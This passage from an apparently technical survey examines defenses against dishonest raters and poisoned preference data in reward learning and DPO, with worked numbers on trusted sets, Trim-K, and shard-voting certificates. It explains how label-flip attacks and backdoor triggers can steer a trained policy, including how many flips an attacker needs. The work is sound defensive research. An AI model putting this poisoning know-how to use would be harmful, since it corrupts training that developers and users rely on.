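- the manager rates at least about log(1/(αβτ))/(βτ²) items.

Neither number grows with the size of the collection, so a manager could in principle search a billion items with the same effort as ten million. If there are more items than raters, though, the work per rater rises in proportion. The table gives both numbers, ignoring constants. The last column uses a smaller value, log(1/α)/(min(α, β)τ²), which Steinhardt and colleagues hoped might be enough but did not prove sufficient.

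| α | β | τ | Ratings per rater | Ratings by the manager | Ratings per rater if the smaller formula holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 million | 5,800 | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 million | 6,900 | 2,300 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 46,000 | 520 | 130 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 9,100 | 69 | 45 |

The requirement in the first row is impractical. At 30 seconds per rating, 3.7 million ratings would take one person about 15 years of full-time work. The requirement also can't be met for a collection of fewer than 3.7 million items, since a rater would run out of items. Accepting a loss of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 requires far fewer ratings, but it could mean choosing items with an average quality of 0.6 when the best average 0.9.

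The manager's share of the work is more reasonable, and Steinhardt and colleagues show that it is close to the minimum when α is no larger than β. If the smaller formula were correct, each rater in the first row would need to work about ten hours, which is feasible for a developer. The idea is therefore worth testing on real ratings, but the proven guarantee requires too much work to be practical. A developer who only wants to measure a failure rate does not need the guarantee, because a random trusted audit takes less work and requires no assumption about α.

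### What the honest raters must be like

The theorem allows dishonest raters to collude and to know everything about how the reliable raters behave, but it assumes that the reliable raters make independent errors. As with majority voting, that assumption is doubtful for language-model judges.

The theorem also assumes that reliable raters roughly agree with the manager about which items are better. Some can be harsher than others, provided that when the manager sees a clear difference in quality, each reliable rater's average scores also differ. The guarantee weakens as that difference in scores shrinks. Suppose items are either good or bad, and each reliable rater is right 60% of the time. A good item then gets a high rating with 60% probability and a bad one with 40%, so a one-point difference in quality becomes a 0.2-point difference in average ratings. The guaranteed limit on the loss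 rises from τ to 6τ. To bring it back to 0.1, the manager would need about 270,000 ratings and each rater about 4.8 billion.

Finally, dishonest raters must not know which items will be checked, so the manager should rate items only after everyone else has finished. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) describes an attack on numerical data in which an adversary who knows the trusted set reflects half of the honest records to the opposite side of the trusted average. The two halves are then equally far from that average, so no one can tell from the trusted set which half is real. Many companies test raters with a fixed set of questions whose answers they know, but this stops working once raters recognize the questions. A developer who relies on a trusted set should draw a new one for each batch of data, after the batch arrives.

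A trusted set also determines whose opinions count as honest. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) uses the same mathematics to recover the preferences of one group of customers, such as students, from a survey that does not record who is a student. A few students rate some randomly chosen products, and the algorithm finds the matching pattern in the survey. If the developer's staff supply the trusted ratings, the method will recover the views of raters who think like the staff and treat other sincere raters as dishonest.

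### Very small honest minorities

Meister and Valiant also worked out how small the honest share can be. In their model, each item has a true yes-or-no value, each reviewer judges r items chosen at random, and honest reviewers err independently with probability p. Recovery is possible if

α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

There are 2^r possible sets of answers to any r items. When α is above this limit, the correct set appears in more than 1/2^r of the reviews, whatever the dishonest reviewers do. At least one other set must then appear in less than 1/2^r of them, and the developer can rule out any such set. Ruling out one set of answers for every group of r items leaves only a few substantially different solutions for the whole collection, and a fixed number of trusted values is enough to choose among them. At or below the limit, dishonest reviewers can make all 2^r sets equally common, so the reviews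 contain no information.

If each reviewer rates ten items and honest reviewers never err, the honest share can be as low as one in 1,024. However, the method needs on the order of n^r reviewers, where n is the number of items and r is the number each reviewer rates. For 1,000 items, that is 10^30 reviewers. If each reviewer rates only two items, the method needs about a million reviewers, which a popular product might have. The honest share must then exceed 25% if honest reviewers never err and 31% if they err 10% of the time. The method could suit a public voting system in which each user casts only a few votes, but only if the honest share is close to a third.

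### Checking the items that raters disagree about

Far fewer records are enough if honest raters are almost always right. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2023) train a classifier on yes-or-no labels from a crowd with a dishonest majority. The developer asks many raters about the same item and can ask a trusted expert a few questions.

A wrong answer can get votes from at most all of the dishonest raters and the few honest ones who err. Their combined share is 1 − α + ηα, where α is the share of raters who are honest and η is the highest error rate of an honest rater on any item. With α = 0.3 and η = 1%, this is 70.3%. If more than 70.3% of raters give the same answer, that answer must be right. Otherwise, at least 29.7% of raters support each answer. The developer can then ask the expert and remove everyone who was wrong, nearly all of whom are dishonest. Dishonest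 raters can avoid removal only by answering correctly. After two such questions, honest raters make up at least 72% of those who remain, and the developer can use ordinary majority votes.

The number of expert questions depends on α but not on the amount of data, and the crowd supplies only a constant multiple of the labels that would be needed if every rater were honest. Zeng and Shen also give a version in which most questions are comparisons, such as which of two responses is more harmful. This version needs fewer labels, but not fewer questions in total.

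The main obstacle is that the proof requires η to be below α/16 (1.9% when α = 0.3) on every item, not just on average. Safety judges disagree with people on about one case in ten, and honest people can share a false belief. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The rule also depends on a correct value of α. If only 10% of raters are honest, the other 90% can agree on a wrong answer and pass the 70.3% threshold. A developer who uses this method should therefore also have the expert check a random sample of items on which the raters agree.

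If at least one of two evaluators is honest, a single trusted label can be enough. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) consider a developer who wants to know which of two models makes fewer errors. Measuring the difference to within one percentage point normally takes on the order of 10,000 true labels. The developer instead asks both evaluators for these labels. If the evaluators disagree on any label, the developer checks one disputed label and from then on believes the evaluator who was right about it.

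This works at α = 1/2, where the symmetry argument rules out any method without trusted data. But the honest evaluator must never be wrong, because a single mistake could lead the developer to believe the dishonest evaluator about everything. The method therefore suits questions with definite answers, such as whether a program passes a test, better than judgments about harm.

### Can a developer trust a judge without reference labels?

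Some methods are designed to work without trusted labels. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores language models by peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping a judge predict other models' answers. If the judge gives another model's answer a probability of 20% at first and 60% after seeing the answer being scored, the score is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. This is meant to make honesty a model's highest-scoring strategy when the other models are honest. Peer prediction offers little protection against an adversary who controls most of the models, because coordinated false answers also predict one another well.

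de Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, claims a formal guarantee for a single judge with no labeled data. The developer gives the judge an item and a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. The judge must produce a similar item with the same label. A verifier then picks one of two checks at random. One tests whether the two items get the same results on the rubric, and the other tests whether corresponding parts of the items meet the same criteria. According to the proof, a judge that does not know the correct label passes each round with a probability of 1/4, so it passes three rounds only once in 64 attempts. This may be optimistic. The paper accepts that a judge can prepare for one of the two checks, and such a judge would seem to pass half of the time, or once in eight attempts over three rounds.

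The method avoids the symmetry argument by assuming that the rubric is known and that the true label is a function of its criteria. In the example of the 100 raters, each of the three groups has its own consistent standard, and nobody can tell from the ratings which standard is right. A known rubric specifies the right standard in advance, so a judge that consistently applies a different one fails the checks. The rubric takes the place of a trusted set, so the guarantee depends on how good the rubric is.

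In de Wynter's experiments, the test was good at detecting judges that used the wrong rubric. GPT-4.1 judged chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with very little labeled data. It passed the test on 86% to 88% of items when it could apply the rubric and on about 1% when it could not. However, the verifier was another copy of GPT-4.1 with a different prompt, so the developer still had to trust that model.

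Passing the test did not mean that a judge's labels were accurate. On artificial data, a simple decision tree passed on every item but labeled only 62% correctly, while OpenAI's o3-mini passed on 81% and labeled almost all of them correctly. The proof assumes that a judge fails the checks exactly when its label is wrong, which was not true of the decision tree. A developer could use the test to reject a judge that does not understand the rubric, but would still need trusted labels to measure the error rate of a judge that passes.

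## Learning a policy from corrupted preference comparisons

Reinforcement learning exploits errors in a reward model, so Mandal and colleagues bound how much less reward the trained policy earns than a target policy would.

### From comparisons to a cautious policy

They describe behavior as a sequence of H steps, where H is the horizon. Each step has a vector of d features with length at most 1, and its reward is a weighted sum of those features. The weight vector θ is unknown and has length at most √d. For a language model, a developer could treat every token as a step, which gives H = 500 for a typical response, or treat the whole response as a single step, which gives H = 1.

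The method has four stages:

1. Rescale the feature differences between paired responses so that they vary equally in every direction, then remove outliers with the filter.
2. Fit the reward weights by trimmed maximum likelihood, which ignores the share ε of comparisons that the model explains worst.
3. Collect all the reward weights that explain the comparisons almost as well as the fitted ones. This is the confidence set.
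4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable weights in that set.

Trimmed maximum likelihood searches for the weights and the subset of (1 − ε)N comparisons that make the recorded preferences in that subset most probable. Trying every subset would take too long, so the algorithm fits the weights, keeps the comparisons that those weights make most probable, and repeats until a round brings almost no improvement. Mandal and colleagues prove that the stopping point is good enough for their bound to hold, even if it is not the best solution.

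Trimming helps because the most damaging label flips are also the least probable records under the model. If the model correctly scores response A three points above B, a flipped label has a probability of only 5%, so trimming removes it early. Trimming is not enough if the adversary can also rewrite the responses, because it could then plant comparisons with extreme features that the model fits easily. This is why the filter runs before trimming.

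The confidence set is needed because the comparisons may leave some of the reward weights almost undetermined, and a policy that maximized the fitted reward might exploit errors in those weights. The pessimistic policy instead maximizes its worst-case advantage over a reference policy across the confidence set. Using an advantage also cancels the additive constant in the reward, which preference data cannot determine.

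At realistic sizes, however, the confidence set is too large to be useful. It contains all weights whose average log-likelihood is within 6εH√d of the best, plus a term that shrinks with more data. With H = 1, d = 256 and ε = 1%, this allowance is 0.96. A model that gives every response the same reward assigns each label a probability of 50%, so its average log-likelihood is −0.69. Log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, so this model is always in the set, whatever the raters said. The set also contains any model that scores the preferred response up to 0.48 points below the rejected one in every comparison. A policy that has to do well under all of these rewards cannot learn much from the data.

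### What the comparisons must cover

A comparison gives information only about features on which the two responses differ. If no pair has one response with medical advice and one without, the data cannot show how raters value medical advice. If only 1% of pairs do, an adversary with ε = 1% can rewrite all of them. Every guarantee of this kind therefore includes a coverage assumption about the honest data, and Mandal and colleagues use three such assumptions.

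Uniform coverage requires the feature differences to vary by at least a minimum amount, ξ, in every direction. Under this assumption, the loss is nearly proportional to ε, and the developer can skip the confidence set. The theorem does not apply to most backdoors, however, because a trigger that never appears in honest comparisons is a direction with no variation.

The second assumption concerns only the directions that matter for the target policy. The relative condition number, α, is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the variation in comparisons involving the target policy to the variation in the recorded comparisons. If α is finite, the loss is at most of order ε^(1/4) for small ε. The target can be any policy that the data covers, so the learned policy is guaranteed to be nearly as good as the best of these.

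The weak dependence on ε comes from the search for the least favorable weights. This search requires an estimate of how the best achievable reward changes with the weights, but an existing robust reinforcement learning routine estimates only the reward itself, with an error of order √ε. The algorithm therefore shifts the weights slightly at random, runs the routine again, and divides the change in estimated reward by the size of the shift. Dividing by a small number magnifies the error, and even the best choice of shift size leaves an error of order ε^(1/4).

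Mandal and colleagues then built a routine that also returns the average features of the policy it finds, which are exactly the rate of change that the search uses. This reduces the loss to order √ε, but it requires the third assumption, a bounded generalized coverage ratio ν, which means that the target policy's average features must lie in directions that the data covers well. Neither of the two weaker assumptions implies the other.

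### The bounds at ε = 1%

The rewards at each step lie between −√d and √d, so no policy can lose more than 2H√d. A bound above this is uninformative. The table sets α, ν and all unspecified constants to 1 and ignores logarithmic factors.

| Coverage assumption | Main terms of the bound | H = 1, d = 256 | H = 500, d = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | nearly proportional to ε | does not apply | does not apply |
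| Relative condition number | H²d√ε + H^(5/4) d^(3/4) ε^(1/4) | 46 | 6.4 million |
| Generalized coverage ratio | H² d^(3/2) √ε | 410 | 102 million |
| Largest possible loss | 2H√d | 32 | 16,000 |

The uniform result does not apply because it requires ξ to be at least 5ε, or 0.05. Feature vectors of length at most 1 differ by at most 2, so their squared differences sum to at most 4 across all directions. With 256 features, the least-covered direction therefore has at most 4/256, or about 0.016. When ε = 1% and H = 1, the theorem covers at most 80 features, since 4/80 = 0.05. Even with 80 perfectly covered features, the bound that holds with 95% probability is about 20 times the largest possible loss, because of a factor left out of the phrase "nearly proportional".

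The √ε bound is also larger than the ε^(1/4) bound in both columns. Although √ε is the better rate, its bound grows faster with the number of features, so it is the smaller of the two only when ε is below about 1/(Hd)³. For 256 features and one step, that is one false comparison in 17 million. The real advantage of the √ε method is that it calls the reinforcement learning routine about 100 times in this example, compared with about 10^18 times for the other method, though it still needs about 43 trillion comparisons.

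Most of these totals come from a general reinforcement learning routine, which a one-step problem arguably does not need. The part of the bound that comes from estimating the reward is much smaller, at κ√ε × d^(1/4), where κ measures how hard it is to infer a difference in scores from a preference probability. If no two responses differ by more than two points, κ is 9.5 and this part is 3.8 points, which is still uninformative because the loss cannot exceed two points. Reducing this part to 0.2 points would require ε to be below 0.003%, or about one false comparison among the 42,500 in Rando and Tramèr's dataset.

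These are upper bounds, so the method may do far better in practice. But Mandal and colleagues tested it only in a simulated grid world, and they describe testing it on language models as a challenge for future work.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several agents, each with its own preferences. It obtains the same rates, nearly ε under uniform coverage and √ε under a weaker assumption, but both procedures are computationally intractable. It also gives a faster algorithm with the √ε rate, but this algorithm finds only a weaker kind of equilibrium among the agents.

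### Sparse errors and random noise

A simpler approach leaves every comparison in the data and lets the model excuse some of them. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a correction δ to the Bradley–Terry formula for each comparison:

P(recorded preference) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ).

A positive δ accounts for a surprising label without changing the scores. The training loss includes a penalty of λ × |δ| so that training uses corrections sparingly. The best δ has a simple formula, and the method, called R³M, takes hardly more computation than ordinary training.

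In effect, R³M limits the size of each comparison's gradient to λ. With λ = 0.1, a flipped label on a pair that the model correctly scores three points apart has about twice the effect of a correct label, compared with about twenty times without the limit. The limit also applies to correct labels to which the model assigns a low probability, so R³M is slower to correct the model's mistakes.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the score differences is at most of order s/n plus a term for ordinary sampling error, where s is the number of false labels and n is the number of comparisons. This bound shrinks to zero with more data only if s grows more slowly than n. That holds if an attacker can submit only a fixed number of labels, but not if a vendor supplies a fixed percentage of them. With 1% false labels, the bound on the typical error never falls below 1.6 points,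 even with the most favorable constants.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer R³M to ordinary training. It sets the penalty to 1/n in a loss averaged over n comparisons. Raising any δ above zero then increases the penalty by more than it improves the likelihood term, so every correction δ is best set to zero, and R³M becomes ordinary maximum likelihood. The proof therefore shows that ordinary training tolerates a few false labels, and the evidence for using the corrections comes from the experiments.

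The language-model results are moderately encouraging. Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B, an open language model, on two public preference datasets and used Claude 3 Sonnet to compare its responses with those of the starting model. Adding R³M to DPO raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summarization. With 800 test prompts per task, chance could account for part of these gains. R³M applied corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summarization comparisons, and Claude's preferences matched the labels less often on these comparisons than on the rest.

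R³M was also tested on a simulated running task with the labels flipped on the clearest comparisons, which is closer to an attack. With about 12.5% of the labels flipped, the policy trained with R³M earned 87% of the reward it could have earned with the true reward function, against 84% for the standard method. With about 25% flipped, R³M still did better, at 21% against 9%, but neither policy was useful.

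Other methods assume that errors are random. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimated probability q that raters prefer one response to the other. It then trains against the worst probability within √(ρq(1 − q)) of q, where ρ sets the amount of caution. If two of three raters prefer A and ρ = 0.1, the method allows for any probability from 52% to 82%. This discourages overconfidence when raters disagree. But when a comparison has only one label, q is 0 or 1, so the allowance is zero and the method is identical to ordinary DPO. It therefore gives no protection against a hostile rater who supplies that label.

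### How many label flips it takes to reach a target

The effect of label flips on DPO is easiest to analyze for a log-linear policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of its features. Let v be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and let z be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. A record contributes a gradient of β(σ(z) − 1)v before its label is flipped and βσ(z)v afterward. The flip therefore changes the gradient by βv, whatever the model's current parameters.

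*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this fact to derive a lower bound on the number of labels an attacker must flip. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a particular target policy. Training stops where the total gradient is zero, so the flips must cancel g, the gradient of the clean loss at the target, summed over all comparisons. If feature vectors have length at most 1, v has length at most 2, and each flip changes the total gradient by a vector of length at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, where ‖g‖ is the length of g.

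For example, suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, β = 0.1, and the clean gradient at the target averages 0.002 per comparison. Then ‖g‖ = 20, and the attacker needs at least 100 flips. This minimum assumes that every flip changes the gradient by the largest possible amount in exactly the direction the attacker needs. Yang and colleagues give a stricter test that accounts for the different directions of the feature differences. If these differences are spread evenly over 256 dimensions and their squared length averages 2, the minimum rises to 512 flips.

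Neither number means that an attack of that size exists. Deciding whether some set of flips reaches a given target is NP-hard in general, but Yang and colleagues describe a fast method that repeatedly picks the comparison best aligned with the remaining gap. In a test with 50 real comparisons, it found all seven flips they had planted. The resulting policy was about 19 times farther from the clean policy than from the target.

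The minimum can certify that no attack with K flips reaches a given target, but a developer would need to know both the target and the clean gradient. The developer cannot compute the clean gradient if some labels may already be false. The certificate is more useful for planning, such as deciding how carefully to protect a checked dataset before sending it to a contractor.

Because g is a sum over comparisons, doubling the number of similar comparisons doubles the minimum number of flips, so the attacker must control a fixed share of the data. Yang and colleagues report that Nika and others reached a similar conclusion in 2025, that attackers who add comparisons instead of flipping labels must add them in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

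This seems to conflict with the experiments in which about the same number of poisoned records worked at every dataset size. The likely explanation is that only comparisons relevant to the attacker's goal make the attack harder. If the target policy differs from the clean one only in how it discusses one company, and 1% of the comparisons involve that company's distinctive features, only those comparisons contribute much to g. If the behavior depends on a trigger that no honest comparison contains, the honest data does not make the attack harder. The only obstacle is then the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which does not grow with the dataset. This explanation is unproven because the theory covers log-linear policies, and most of those experiments used whole neural networks.

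### Removing the most influential comparisons

The constant shift can also be used for defense. A comparison's score, s = β‖v‖, is the most that flipping its label could change its gradient. Flipping the label changes the sign of v but not its length, so a developer can compute every score without knowing which labels are false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes Trim-K, which deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. A softer version gives high-scoring comparisons less weight instead of deleting them.

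Trim-K does not try to identify false labels. It limits the harm that any K flips could do, at the cost of discarding honest information. The guarantee compares the gradient under Trim-K on the attacked data with the gradient of ordinary DPO on clean data. With N comparisons and a cutoff c, the highest score that remains, the two differ by at most

(Kc + sum of the K highest scores)/N + Kc/(N − K).

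The first term is the cost of deleting honest comparisons, and the second is the effect of flips among those that remain.

Suppose N = 10,000, K = 100 and β = 0.1, the 100 highest scores all equal the maximum possible value of 0.2, and the cutoff is 0.15. The first term is (15 + 20)/10,000 = 0.0035 and the second is 15/9,900 = 0.0015, for a total of 0.005. Without any defense, 100 flips can change the average gradient by at most 100 × 0.2/10,000 = 0.002, so Trim-K has the weaker guarantee, with a bound 2.5 times as large.

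The same holds in general, because the first term always includes the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, which is exactly the limit for undefended DPO. Trim-K may still do better in practice. If the deleted comparisons resemble the others, removing them does almost no harm, and only the 0.0015 remains. But a developer would need clean labels to show this. Yang and colleagues caution that their guarantee "does not rank robust DPO methods".

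Dividing the gradient bound by the curvature of the loss gives a bound on the error in the model's parameters. The curvature measures how strongly training pulls the parameters back after a disturbance. It is at most β² × 1/4 × the variance of the feature differences in the least-covered direction. If the feature differences have an average squared length of 2, spread evenly over 256 dimensions, that variance is 0.0078 and the curvature is about 0.00002. The parameters could then be off by up to 0.005/0.00002, or about 250.

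The proof already assumes that training stays within some distance R of the starting point, so the clean and attacked parameters are at most 2R apart. In this example, the bound is above 2R for every R, because a larger R also lowers the curvature. The bound therefore adds nothing to the assumption. The same division gives about 100 for undefended DPO, which is no more informative.

A penalty for moving away from the starting parameters raises the curvature. With the penalty strength of 0.001 that Yang and colleagues use in their experiments, the bound becomes about 4.9 + 0.98R. At R = 20, the bound is 24.5, which improves on the 40 that the assumption already implies but is still much too weak to show how the policy behaves. The corresponding limit on the KL divergence, which measures how much two policies' probabilities differ, is about 300. The largest value that Yang and colleagues measured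 in their main tests, for any method under any attack, was 1.08.

### Tests with 30% of the labels flipped

Those tests used 160,000 training comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from Reddit. Yang and colleagues used a small, frozen language model to turn each response into 384 features, and trained only a log-linear policy on top of these. They flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the comparisons with the highest scores, and with their own targeted attack. The table shows the KL divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learns from clean data, so lower is better.

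| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-score flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO corrected for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, designed for shifts in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

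Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that it deletes, but an attacker who knew about the defense would flip different ones. Even though the targeted attack was not designed to evade Trim-K, only 42% of its flips were among the deleted comparisons, and the policy trained with Trim-K ended up farther from the clean policy than the one trained with undefended DPO.

The correction for random noise performed best against random flips but worst against targeted ones. At an assumed noise rate of 30%, it gives each recorded label a weight of 1.75 and the reversed label a weight of −0.75. This weighting cancels out random errors but amplifies a coordinated pattern of false labels. Developers who expect an attack should not treat the method's good results on noisy labels as a reason to use it.

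Against the targeted attack, the penalty accounted for most of the improvement, reducing the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Trim-K reduced it further to 0.118. The penalty works by keeping the model close to its starting point, which also prevents it from learning everything that honest raters teach. Even without an attack, the penalized policy had a divergence of 0.069 from the clean one. WDPO makes this trade-off more extreme, with a divergence of about 0.1 in every column.

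The "no attack" column also makes Trim-K look better than it should, because Yang and colleagues assumed the developer knew there was no attack and set K to zero. When they used K = 48,000 on clean data, Trim-K had a divergence of 0.018 and the softer version 0.007.

The trade-off looks worse for smaller, more plausible attacks. In tests with 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, the penalized methods beat ordinary DPO when 20% or more of the labels were flipped. When 5% were flipped, they ended up farther from the clean policy than ordinary DPO on all three datasets, with a divergence of 0.030 compared with 0.015 on the Stanford data.

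Choosing K was also difficult. In another experiment, 20% of the labels were false, and Yang and colleagues picked the K that brought the policy closest to the clean one on held-out data. For the versions without a penalty, the best K in 16 of 18 runs was 0, which means no trimming. A real developer has no clean policy to compare with and would have to guess K.

All of these results measure the average distance from a policy trained on clean data, not the quality or safety of the responses, so they could miss a backdoor.

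### Which assumptions hold for a language model?

Every guarantee in this section requires a model that is linear in fixed features. When DPO trains a whole neural network, the shift caused by a label flip depends on the current parameters, so a comparison that looks harmless at first can become influential later. The loss can also have many local minima, and the curvature argument no longer works. Mandal and colleagues rely on a similar property of linear rewards to find the least favorable weights. Nika and colleagues say they assume linear rewards partly because they know of no corruption-robust version of maximum likelihood for more general reward functions.

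A developer can satisfy this assumption with a small reward head on the features of a frozen, trusted language model. The model could generate 100 responses to each prompt, and the head could choose among them. Yang and colleagues tested a setting close to this one. False preferences could then affect only which of the trusted model's responses is chosen. This limit on the damage is easy to justify and does not depend on any of the bounds above.

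The developer must also set ε and K but cannot check either value from the data. Yang and colleagues' guarantee fails if K is too low, and setting K too high discards honest comparisons. Trimmed maximum likelihood has the same problem with ε.

Developers can partly control coverage. A developer who controls the prompts and responses can compute exactly how the features vary across pairs, then request more comparisons in directions with little variation or remove those features. With hundreds of features, some directions will still have little variation because the total variation is limited.

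Covering the trained policy's behavior is harder, because its responses drift away from those that raters compared. A developer can measure this drift by computing the features of the policy's responses and comparing their variation with that of the training pairs. Where the policy's responses vary in directions that the training pairs don't cover, the old comparisons give no assurance about the reward, and the developer needs new labels from trusted reviewers.

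## Certificates from training on separate shards and voting

Trim-K and similar methods come with guarantees only for linear models, but a developer can get a certificate for any kind of model, including a whole neural network, by training many copies on separate parts of the data and letting them vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced this method for image classifiers. It has three steps:

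1. Split the training data into disjoint parts, called shards, using a fixed rule that depends only on the record itself.
2. Train one model on each shard.
3. Give every model the same input, and return the output with the most votes.

Adding or removing one record changes one shard, so it can change at most one vote. A changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two, when the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains it. A lead of at least 2k + 1 therefore certifies the output against k changes. Suppose 14 of 20 models label an answer safe and six label it unsafe. The lead is 8, which exceeds the 7 needed for k = 3, so no three changes can reverse the verdict. Four changes could produce a 10–10 tie, which the tie-breaking rule would decide.

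The certificate also works when the data already contains false records. If the lead is large enough on the data the developer has, training on clean data that differs by at most k records would have produced the same output. The developer does not need to know which records are false or what a backdoor's trigger looks like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate covers prompts that contain a trigger, provided the backdoor would not work without poisoned training data. A bound on average error does not guarantee the output on those prompts.

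If a record's shard depends on its whole content, altering the record can move it to another shard and so affect two votes. Levine and Feizi count such an alteration as two changes. With preference pairs, a developer can assign each pair to a shard by its prompt and responses but not its label, so that flipping the label affects only one shard. Training must also be repeatable, with fixed random seeds and a fixed order of records, or the same data could produce different votes.

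### Shard size limits the certified share

Even a unanimous vote among S models certifies at most about S/2 changes. If each shard has n records, the certificate can therefore cover at most 1/(2n) of the data, regardless of the dataset's size. With 100 records per shard, it can cover up to 0.5% of the data, and covering 1% requires shards of 50 records or fewer.

Models trained on so few records are often inaccurate. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The median certificate is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

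| Shards | Accuracy, separate training | Median certificate | Accuracy, shared features | Median certificate, label flips only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |

In the version with shared features, all the models use features learned without labels from the whole set of images, and only the labels are divided into shards. The certificate is valid only if the attacker can change labels but not images. Accuracy barely falls as the number of shards grows, and the certificate covers changes to up to 0.8% of the labels.

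The same approach suits a small reward head trained on the features of a frozen, trusted language model. A developer who controls the prompts and responses could train 500 heads on 500 shards of preference labels and let them vote on which response is better. With 4,096 weights each, the heads would together have about two million weights, far fewer than the language model. But Levine and Feizi's results are for images, so the developer would have to test how accurately such heads predict preferences.

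*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that any other defense can do much better than sharding. According to the conjecture, if an accurate prediction requires n clean records, a dataset of N records can tolerate only on the order of N/n false ones. Sharding comes within a constant factor of this limit if it uses the training method that needs the fewest records. If the conjecture is true, large improvements in certificates will require models that learn from less data.

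### Exact certificates for label flips

The 2k + 1 rule assumes that one false record is enough to change a model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many label flips it takes to change each model's vote. They then find the fewest flips that would change the overall result by solving a version of the knapsack problem, which a computer can do quickly. In the 14–6 example, suppose each model needs five flips to change its vote. An attacker then needs 4 × 5 = 20 flips even to force a tie, so the certificate covers 19 flips instead of three.

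Finding the number of flips for each model is harder. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do this for infinitely wide neural networks, whose training is equivalent to that of a simpler kind of model called a kernel method. In one version, with strong enough regularization, the choice between two outputs depends only on the sign of a sum, to which each training record contributes its label (+1 or −1) multiplied by its similarity to the input. An attacker can change the sign with the fewest flips by flipping the labels with the largest contributions first. For example, if 42,500 comparisons contribute an average of 0.02 in favor of response A, the sum is 850. If no contribution exceeds 0.5, each flip lowers the sum by at most 1, so an attacker needs at least 850 flips, or 2% of the labels.

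Using more shards can weaken these certificates. On CIFAR-10, one version had a median certificate of 219 label flips with ten shards but 173 with 1,000 shards. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that a single model trained on all the data did even better than the ensembles, with some predictions still certified at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. This suggests that heavy sharding mainly compensates for not knowing how the individual models respond to false labels.

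These certificates are exact only in the limit of infinite width. The output of a real network can differ by an amount of order ln(w)/√w, where w is the width of its narrowest layer. At w = 4,096 this is 0.13, ignoring constant factors, so the method does not certify an ordinary language model. It applies directly to kernel methods, including a linear reward head trained with the same strong regularization. That may be its most practical use for a developer whose raters control only labels.

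### Why generated text needs a different certificate

A classifier produces one label, but a language model produces a sequence of tokens, each of which depends on the earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* why this dependence breaks the older certificate. A certificate for the fifth token assumes that the first four stay the same. If an attacker changes the first token, the models receive different text when they vote on the fifth, and the old vote counts no longer apply.

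The older certificate also counts every change to the output as equally bad, although most rewordings are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between stability, where an attacker cannot change any token, and validity, where an attacker cannot produce a specified harmful output. If a user asks how to clean a kitchen counter, changing the first word of the answer from "You" to "To" breaks stability but does no harm. A validity certificate can rule out dangerous advice, such as mixing bleach with ammonia, without protecting the exact wording of everything else.

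Their method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, finds how many votes an attacker would have to move to make a chosen token win. The most efficient attack gives the target votes taken from the leading token until that token is level with the second, then from both, and so on. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply, with 12 votes for "You", six for "I", two for "To" and none for "Sure". The lead of six certifies only that "You" still wins after any two changes. But five changes in favor of "Sure" give it five votes while "I" still has six, so the vote is certified against five changes that aim to produce "Sure".

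To certify a longer passage, the token version repeats this calculation at each position and takes the smallest result. For validity, it gives the models the start of a harmful sentence and checks whether an attacker could make them produce its next token. This is conservative, because an attacker has to win the vote at every position to produce the whole sentence. Voting token by token is also slow, because all the models must vote on one token before any can continue.

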